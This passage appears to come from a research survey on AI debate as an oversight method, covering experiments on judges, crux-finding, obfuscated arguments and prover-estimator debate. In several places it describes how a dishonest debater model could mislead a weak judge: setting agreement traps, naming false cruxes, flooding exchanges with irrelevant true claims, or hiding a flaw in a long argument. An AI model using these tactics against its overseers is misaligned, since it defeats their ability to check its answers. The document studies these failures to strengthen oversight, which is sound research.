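Under Dung's semantics, an argument whose only attacker has been defeated is accepted just as fully as one that nothing attacked. Researchers call this recovery reinstatement, but people's confidence recovers only partly. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, gave 20 people in Dubai short arguments and asked how confident they were in the conclusion, from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one example, Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The objection is that the battery was changed today, and the reply is that it can't have been, because the garage was closed. Average confidence was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply.

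In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found the same pattern with 103 people. Confidence was 5.61 at first and 5.21 after the reply. In two further experiments, showing all three arguments at once produced similar final ratings, while explaining the general rules beforehand, such as that a car stops if its battery fails, raised the ratings but didn't eliminate the difference.

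One explanation is that hearing an objection makes people think of others. The replies may also have been too weak to defeat the objections. When Rahwan and colleagues asked a separate group how confident they were in the objections, the replies lowered that confidence only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means as likely false as true. For example, someone could have changed Alex's battery at home. People who still half believe an objection have good reason to doubt the argument it attacks. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that participants may understand such examples differently from the experimenters, and question how far studies of how people argue can show how they should argue.

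A debater could make a judge doubt a true claim by raising objections that it knows will fail. A judge who has read about broken old clients may remain uneasy about the patch even after Bob concedes that those clients are retired. To limit this effect, the overseer can ask the judge only about d and let the program compute the verdict. But the unease could also mean that the graph is missing a real objection, so the judge should be able to say what still worries them, and the debaters should have to answer it as a new argument.

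People also accept some arguments that grounded semantics leaves undecided. In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared single replies to an objection with pairs of replies that contradict each other. In one example, the argument was that Cody can't escape by flying because Cody doesn't fly, and the objection was that Cody is a bird. One reply said that Cody is a rabbit, and the other said that Cody is a cat. As with the contradictory replies about the nightly backup, grounded semantics leaves the original argument undecided and preferred semantics accepts it. Participants' confidence in the original argument recovered about as much as it did after a single reply, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

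A judge who reads both replies about the backup will probably think the objection has been answered, even if the program labels it undecided and both replies are false. The record should therefore include a clear note that nobody has checked either reply.

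## Testing whether the judge decides better

Giving a judge one small claim to check is worthwhile only if the judge then reaches the right answer more often. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, from the rules to the graph to the check, but experiments from 2026 test several of its parts and some simpler alternatives.

Earlier work left the value of debate itself uncertain. Debate did best when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not, as with Michael and colleagues' science-fiction stories. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks where the judge could see all the evidence but was weaker than the debaters. On those tasks, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

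### Letting the models change their answers

The experiment that comes closest to testing crux-finding used Disagreement Resolution, the protocol in which two models look for the crux together and either may adopt the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues took expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The two models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in 367 cases, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking in the other 253. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

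In each turn, each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists the conflicts between the two positions, names the side with the stronger argument on each, and keeps its answer or switches. It also restates its reasoning in a few steps and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns, and the judge then chooses an answer.

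Jiang and colleagues compared this with a five-round debate in which neither model could switch, and with two experts who argued without seeing each other's work. The table gives the average accuracy over the three collections and two judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
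| Two independent experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge. But judges scored slightly below 50% after a debate, and they would have scored 50% by choosing between the two answers at random, because one was always right. The judge alone did far worse because it had to choose from all the options. Overall, the judges would also have done better if they had ignored the discussion and always accepted the first answer from Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2.

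An overseer may not know which model is better, so that last comparison is a little unfair. Jiang and colleagues also ran the protocols on a smaller sample in which each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the same 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. Trusting either model throughout would have scored about 50%, so the Disagreement Resolution result is better evidence that discussion moves the models towards the truth. But when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only about 35%.

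### What was left for the judge

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement in 607 of the 619 exchanges that ran to completion, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. Only 12 disputes reached the judge unresolved, so deciding all of them correctly would have raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The judge wasn't asked to check a crux in those 12 cases either. Its instructions contained the two final answers, the reasoning for each and a note of whether the models agreed, but not their lists of conflicts. The experiment therefore supports letting models revise their answers, but gives almost no evidence about whether a weak judge can settle a dispute by checking the claim it depends on.

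In one published example, the judge missed the crux. The models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and never uses 6. The crux was whether GPT-4o's sum used all four numbers, which any judge could check by counting. Claude didn't list this conflict until the third turn, by which time both models had settled on 3/7. The judge approved their answer, citing their agreement and the coherence of their reasoning.

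The result for stronger judges is consistent with this. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 arguing, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Extra skill can help a judge learn from a debate, but it makes little difference if the judge nearly always accepts an agreement. The procedure for finding a crux is meant to use the judge's skill, so its results should improve with a better judge.

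### Agreement on the wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on a wrong answer. The published accuracies imply that at least 215 of the 607 agreements, more than a third, were agreement traps, even though one of the models had started with the right answer every time.

In the puzzle about 24, each model adopted the other's answer in the first turn and switched back in the second. If Claude had not switched back, both models would have agreed on 6, the wrong answer. Much depended on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its decisions, and about two in five of those changes were from right to wrong.

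The models' reported confidence was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and measured the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always reports high confidence scores 0.0625 on right answers and 0.5625 on wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 when it ended a turn with the right answer and 0.54 when it ended with the wrong one, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time.

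This also weakens the theoretical case for collaboration. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a weak enough judge, collaboration beats debate if the models are well calibrated, so that their confidence matches how often they are right. They show that the models agree on the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time, where β is the squared gap just described. With only three confidence levels, β is at least 0.0625, so the guarantee is at most 50%. The theorem may hold for better calibrated models, but it can't explain the gains in this experiment.

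The protocol assumes that both models are honest. A dishonest model could set an agreement trap by refusing to change its answer until a more flexible opponent gave in, and a weak judge would then approve the result. In a debate, the honest side's objection would at least be on the record. Jiang and colleagues tried telling one model to seek agreement and, separately, selecting its most persuasive messages. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%, but neither change gave a model a wrong answer to defend, so neither tests dishonesty.

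Discussion among similar judges can have the same effect. When Carro and colleagues put judges in groups with little diversity, judges who held the minority view gave up correct beliefs more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. For human judges, weighted voting was the most accurate method, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. If several people check a crux, it therefore seems safer for them to vote separately than to talk until they agree.

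Models can also share a mistake from the start. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert, and had them decide over two rounds whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. On six collections of claims, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single GPT-5 mini to 4.4 points below it. The panel differed from GPT-5 mini in both the model used and the discussion, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji compared the panel with another single model, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

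The panel's second-round arguments were mostly close in meaning to what the agents had already written. The advocate and the expert also tended to err on the same claims, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93, where 1 would mean identical errors. If both debaters accept a false premise, it never becomes a disputed claim in an argument graph, so a relevance test would not select it and the judge would not check it. Using debaters from different developers might help, though Ji didn't test that.

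### Whether judges check or defer

A judge can use an opponent's criticism by looking into it or by taking the opponent's word for it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to distinguish these two uses. One model solved a problem, another decided freely whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

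They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 60.8% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains halved with a simpler prompt. The judges improved mainly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges, reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a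 critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

In the three successful pairings, the judges nearly always did some checking of their own, but their scores were within three points of the critic's, so it is hard to say how much the checking added. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and examined cases where the critic was wrong. In one successful pairing, the judge's recall, roughly how often it gave the right verdict, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

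A judge who defers to the critic can't be more accurate than the critic, and so is poorly placed to oversee one that might lie. Looking up a fact in a source outside the debate at least gives the judge a way to discover that the critic is wrong.

A commenter objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, because nobody had to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their setup was not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller gains of about 11 points on the puzzles, 8 on code for the stronger pairing, and 2 to 5 on mathematics.

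Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message did as well as those who also read the rebuttals, and in the successful pairings their verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. This weakens the case for a procedure built on long exchanges. But a critic of a program can often give a complete counterexample in its first message, whereas Bob had no reason to mention the early release of the lock until Alice brought up the lock. Replies may matter more in disputes of that kind, but we can't tell from Elasky and colleagues' tasks.

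### Checking the wrong claim

In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a weaker model, the verifier, concentrates on one claim at a time. A prover answers a question and breaks its case into three to five claims. The verifier then accepts the case, rejects it, or asks the prover to justify the claim it finds most suspicious. This continues for up to 12 turns. The paper treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

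With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers to a difficult subset of GPQA met this standard, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, answers that met the standard were right less often than the others (15.2% compared with about 22%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted the ones it couldn't assess at all. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers that met the standard were again right more often than the others (59.0% compared with 31.0%).

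The protocol assumes an honest prover. A verifier might also spend all its turns on a claim that is doubtful but makes no difference to the answer. In the patch dispute, for example, it could keep asking whether old clients use other code.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests such distractions can do harm. The experiment used three invented worlds, each with a page of history and politics, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, with one defending a wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the page, but could ask a third model whether it supported particular statements from the debate. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

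| Facts the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. In about 80% of the cases where checking turned the smaller judge's right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole case. The larger judge was more often misled by bad answers from the third model. In one case it asked whether the page stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the third model answered "no" instead of "not addressed".

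The experiment was small, with 39 debates in the 20-check condition, and it used older models. Even so, it is the most direct evidence that the choice of claim matters. A relevance test is designed to prevent the smaller judge's mistake by leaving out true statements that can't affect the outcome. It would not prevent a source from giving a wrong answer, and that error could be worse after the test because the whole verdict would depend on one check.

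### Spending the same effort another way

Structured procedures use more computation than a single judgment, so a fair test has to compare them with other ways of using that computation. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared several uses of computation on 300 real-world claims, giving each method the same fixed evidence.

Their most structured method, the Tribunal, has much in common with an argument graph. Two models propose quotations for and against the claim, and code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side proposed it or for what purpose. Code applies a fixed rule to the quotations that survive, and either returns a verdict or abstains.

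| Method | Right, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge, a model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One judge, a model with 27 billion parameters | 156 |
| Majority vote of five readings by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| Smaller judge, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own whenever there was one | 195 |

Asking the same small model five times and counting the votes worked as well as using the Tribunal as a second opinion, at a similar cost. Used alone, the Tribunal did worse than the small judge because it abstained on almost half the claims, though it was right about four times in five when it decided. The Tribunal also records the quotations behind each verdict, which voting does not, but this did not make its verdicts more accurate than the vote's.

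Repeated sampling is a strong alternative elsewhere too. Sedoc and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question eight times. All eight answers matched on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This is higher than the verifier's 84.2%, but the verifier needed only about three calls per question. The two methods made different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where both gave a confident answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

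Comparing a new method only with a single expert can therefore make it look better than it is. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), two expert models defend answers they actually hold, and a weaker judge uses structured argument to decide between them. This consistently beat single experts across six tasks, some multilingual and some involving images. But that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the structured argument and how much from adding a second expert. Elasky and colleagues did test a second expert that argued for its own answer, but on code it still did worse than the critic in their successful pairing.

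The same test applies to methods that compute a verdict from a graph. Qnt-Arg improved only slightly on its own starting estimate, and ArgLLM did not reliably outperform asking the model directly.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies compares ways of choosing the claim that the judge checks. To compare them, researchers could record a set of disputes once, prepare four versions of each, and give each version to different judges.

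| Version | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything the debaters wrote |
| Prompted crux | The claim that the debaters name when someone asks what their disagreement depends on |
| Crux found by relevance | The claim, or smallest set of claims, that would settle the main argument's status in the graph |
| Random claim | A disputed claim chosen by chance |

The judges should have the same time and the same tools in every version. If only some of them could search the log or run the program, the experiment would measure the value of the tools. They should also see a short explanation of how each claim bears on the answer, and its length should be the same however the claim was chosen. The random claim shows how much of any benefit comes from checking any claim at all. With only two disputed claims, a random pick would be the crux half the time, so the disputes need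 to be larger than the one about the patch, with perhaps five or more disputed claims each.

Some disputes should be natural disagreements, like the 620 in Jiang and colleagues' study. In others, one debater should defend an answer it knows to be wrong, and know how the overseer will choose the claim to check. It could then name a false crux, contest arrows in the graph, or flood the exchange with true but tangential points. Prompting a model to do this is an easy way to start, but a model trained to win would be a harder and more realistic test. A few disputes should have two wrong answers, which Jiang and colleagues excluded. In these, a correct check could refute one wrong answer and lead the judge to accept the other.

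To measure whether a crux is correct, researchers need disputes where they already know what the answer depends on. For disputes about code, they could write two versions of a program that differ in one fact, such as whether the program releases a lock before or after a write, so that one version is safe and the other isn't. A correct crux is then a claim that is true of one version and false of the other. This wouldn't work for disagreements that arise naturally, where researchers could usually measure only whether the final verdict was right.

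The second measure is the judge's accuracy when given the crux, calculated separately for correct and incorrect cruxes. Low accuracy with correct cruxes would mean that the judge can't perform the check or doesn't see how it bears on the answer. Low accuracy with incorrect cruxes would mean that the method of choosing claims misleads people, as it did in the invented worlds. In the relevance version, the researchers should record both the judge's own verdict and the one the program computes from the check, because a judge who mistrusts a bad graph may be right.

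The third measure is the share of disputes in which a method finds no crux. These disputes have to stay in the total, since a method could otherwise look accurate by attempting only the easy ones. If s is that share, c the share of chosen claims that are correct cruxes, a₁ and a₀ the judge's accuracy with correct and incorrect ones, and b the accuracy of whatever the judge does when there is no crux, then:

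overall accuracy = (1 − s)(c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀) + s × b

Suppose a method finds a crux in 80% of disputes, and 70% of those cruxes are correct. The judge is right 90% of the time with a correct crux, 50% with an incorrect one, and 60% with no crux, when they must read the transcript. The judge's accuracy is then 78% when the method finds a crux, and 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 60% = 74.4% across all disputes. This is well below the 90% measured only on disputes with correct cruxes.

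The last measure is resource use, which should include the judge's time as well as the calls to models that draw and check the graph. If the relevance version uses three times as many resources as the transcript, the fair comparison is with a vote of three judges who each read the transcript. It would also be worth including a single critique with no replies, which used the fewest resources of the methods that worked for Elasky and colleagues.

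The experiment would need about 360 judgments for each version, or more than 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Analysing honest and dishonest debaters separately would require twice as many. For comparison, Carro and colleagues' five human experiments had 507 participants in total. A first round could use weaker models as judges, but Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges and did not reliably help model judges, which is a reason to test people as well.

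If judges did as well with the prompted crux as with the one found by relevance, even against dishonest debaters, the overseer wouldn't need the graph. If they did as well with the random claim too, the benefit would come from checking facts in general. If they did best with the full transcript, narrowing the dispute would be removing something they needed.

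## When no single claim can be found

Some disputes have no single claim for the judge to check, even when the graph is accurate. A long argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. The debaters may have many small disagreements but no large one. Or they may agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. Each problem has different signs, and a judge who recognises them can often learn something, though not always enough to reach a verdict.

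### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano's rules handled evasive and ambiguous debaters but not obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob, who is honest, says that it does. He runs a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors. His proof that the test is reliable has two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that if the lemma is true, the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

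Alice says that the number has no such factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none between X and the number's square root. (She can stop there because a composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root.) She chooses X so that the smallest factor is about equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows that one of her claims is false, but he has to guess which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor himself by halving the range about a thousand times. In the game about counting the primes below 16, he could dispute the wrong half because he could count the primes.

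Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that one of his two steps must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Suppose both debaters keep splitting their claims until each argument has 1,024 small ones. All of Bob's claims are true, and exactly one of Alice's is false. A judge who checks 20 of Alice's claims at random will find the false one only about 2% of the time. Otherwise, every claim the judge checks in either argument is true, and each debater still insists that the other's argument contains a mistake.

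Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a judge. Bob could explain that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find a mistake is better evidence in his case. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no such difference between those arguments and the honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim.

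They also give a method from formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement P that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If P is true, it is the second, because F is false. Otherwise, it is the first. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new statement each time, and exactly one of the resulting four claims is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

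### What the graph does with a hidden flaw

Suppose Alice argues that a patch is safe because the program takes the lock correctly in each of the 1,000 places where it writes data, but the 417th write doesn't take the lock. Pointing this out would defeat her argument, but Bob doesn't know about it, so the attack isn't in the graph. Since nothing attacks Alice's argument, grounded semantics accepts it even though it is wrong.

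Bob could argue that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false, without saying which. If the overseer lets this attack succeed, Alice's argument is out. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about 1,000 true claims, so this rule would defeat every long argument. If the overseer doesn't let it succeed, long false arguments will stand. The semantics can't distinguish a false argument from a true one here, because the arguments and arrows are the same in both cases.

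The relevance test doesn't help either. If Bob disputes all 1,000 claims, each is relevant, because any one of them could overturn the result. Finding one false claim would be enough to show that the patch is unsafe, but nobody knows which claim to check, and showing that the patch is safe would require checking them all.

The overseer can detect this situation by asking Bob for probabilities. If he thinks there is a 90% chance of a flaw somewhere in Alice's argument, but at most a 1% chance that any particular claim is false, he can't locate the flaw. Searching the argument for a crux is then unlikely to work, although Bob could be wrong that there is a flaw.

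Bob should then explain why he expects a flaw. Perhaps he ran the program overnight and found records missing in the morning. That is a separate argument against the patch, and the judge can check it by repeating the run. Bob's primality test plays the same role in the RSA example. The hardest cases are those where the honest debater can't convey the reason to the judge, for instance because it is an intuition formed by seeing many similar problems.

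### Estimating instead of pointing

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, is the main reply to this problem. It no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits up the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, sets out these steps:

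1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A program uses Bob's probabilities to draw a random set of true and false values for the subclaims, and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
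5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities as the test.

The stakes rise from round to round, so a Bob who lies early and tells the truth later loses more than he gained.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the stakes are 1, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

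A dishonest Bob could use the same doubts against a true argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small errors. The protocol defines this with a stability condition, which is unrelated to stable extensions and to the stable status of an argument. Suppose errors affect the subclaims at random, and each subclaim has at most an ε chance of ending up with the wrong value. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors.

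| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| It depends on one particular subclaim | 1 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it, and 66 do | About 4 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| All 1,000 subclaims must be true | 1,000 |

With 66 papers in favour, at least 17 of them (about a quarter) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but with 50 in favour, one wrong paper is enough. The first row describes the original patch dispute, where only the early release of the lock mattered. An argument can therefore be stable even if it has a crux, but problems arise when there are a thousand places where the crux might be.

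The paper proves that if Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she splits a claim. It also proves that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward. This second result holds even if her argument is unstable. Instability can therefore stop Alice from establishing a true conclusion, but it doesn't let her gain by lying.

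These guarantees concern rewards averaged over many questions, so they are more useful for training debaters than for deciding one dispute. Bob's computation is modest only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

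*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other researchers, and Barnes responded in the comments. She praised the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Her problem was how to distinguish a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve it. The condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. He added that the two debaters must have similar knowledge and abilities, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

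### A simpler protocol and a first test

Li and colleagues have since found a protocol that needs the same kind of stability but gives stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If he shows that her argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, she loses. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

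In the example with 99 papers, Bob draws from the 66 that Alice says support her. If most papers don't support her, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so he has about a one in four chance of drawing a false one. If Alice splits claims three times and ρ is at most 4 each time, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Running 191 debates, each with one human judgment, raises this to 95%. Checking the whole argument could take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

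Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better than theirs on the same argument. For Alice's 1,000 claims about the lock, any such protocol would need on the order of 1,000 judgments. Further changes to the rules of debate are therefore unlikely to help with such an argument. Alice would have to find one in which several independent pieces of evidence support the conclusion, and would still support it if a few were wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent. This may be difficult, since two sets of tests written by the same model could easily miss the same fault.

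The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages, using larger models in place of the human judge at the last step. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

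Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, not just to the models' size. That conclusion seems premature, because a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts is a poor test of the incentives, and the experiment included no arguments designed to hide a flaw. The experiment does show that an overseer needs more than a proof about ideal players to train real ones.

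### Many small differences

In other disputes the debaters can say exactly where they disagree, but no single disagreement matters much. Suppose Alice and Bob are asked whether a team will finish rewriting a program by June. They have ten independent pieces of evidence, such as the team's record and the age of the code. Alice thinks each piece alone would raise an undecided person's estimate of the chance of finishing on time from 50% to 55%, while Bob thinks each would lower it to 45%.

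These small differences add up to opposite conclusions. For Alice, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of finishing on time by 55/45, or about 1.22. Ten pieces multiply them by about 7.4, which turns even odds into a probability of 88%. By the same calculation, Bob's probability is 12%. The table shows how Alice's probability changes as she adopts Bob's view of more pieces.

| Pieces on which Alice adopts Bob's view | Alice's probability |
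|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 40% |

No single claim would change Alice's answer, so there is no crux. An argument graph could easily suggest one anyway. If Alice answered nine of Bob's objections and left the tenth unanswered, grounded semantics would make the tenth look decisive, although conceding it would only lower her probability from 88% to 83%. To avoid this, the overseer can ask each debater how much its probability would change if a given claim were true or false.

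In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put questions of this kind to 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group, who were experts in the field, put the risk at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most.

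One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected an answer to a top question like this to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

An average can hide a rare but large change. If an answer had a 10% chance of closing half of a 20-point gap and otherwise changed nothing, it would also close one point on average. So an overseer should look at the effect of each possible answer as well as the average. The study was small, its participants were people, not AI systems, and the 2030 deadline excluded questions that might have mattered more later. But the participants were trying to find cruxes together, which debaters who want to win may not do.

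The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40%, and the sceptical group put it at 30%. So part of their original disagreement was probably about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take. A judge may learn more by asking which version of the question the debaters agree on than by searching again for a crux.

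Random checks are more useful here than when an argument has one hidden flaw. Suppose Bob is right about eight of the ten pieces of evidence about the rewrite, and the judge can check three. If the judge picks them at random, at least two will favour Bob 93% of the time. This assumes the pieces matter about equally and the judge checks them correctly. The judge should then report a probability and list the pieces checked, without presenting any one of them as the reason for the verdict.

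### Disagreement about values and standards

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a patch would double the program's speed and lose about one write in ten million. Alice thinks this is a good trade. Bob thinks a company should never knowingly lose its customers' data. Reading the code won't settle their dispute, because they already agree about what it does.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that some disputes of this kind have no rational resolution. He thought argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences, and that a disagreement is deep when people dispute that background. His examples were abortion and affirmative action, where people can agree on many facts and still disagree about who or what has moral standing.

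Wright separates two claims in Fogelin's position. The modest one is that people can't resolve some disputes by giving each other arguments. The more radical one is that these disputes can't be rationally resolved in any way. The modest claim could be true without the radical one. Godden's *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* discusses cases in which reason helps resolve a deep disagreement. Richard Feldman goes further and counts suspending judgment as a rational resolution. An overseer who declines to give a verdict is doing roughly that.

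*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) notes that argumentation scholars have tended to read Fogelin as describing a lack of common ground. On that reading, the problem arises in the opening stage of a critical discussion, in which the parties agree on their starting points. Pragma-dialectics suggests several responses, but none guarantees agreement.

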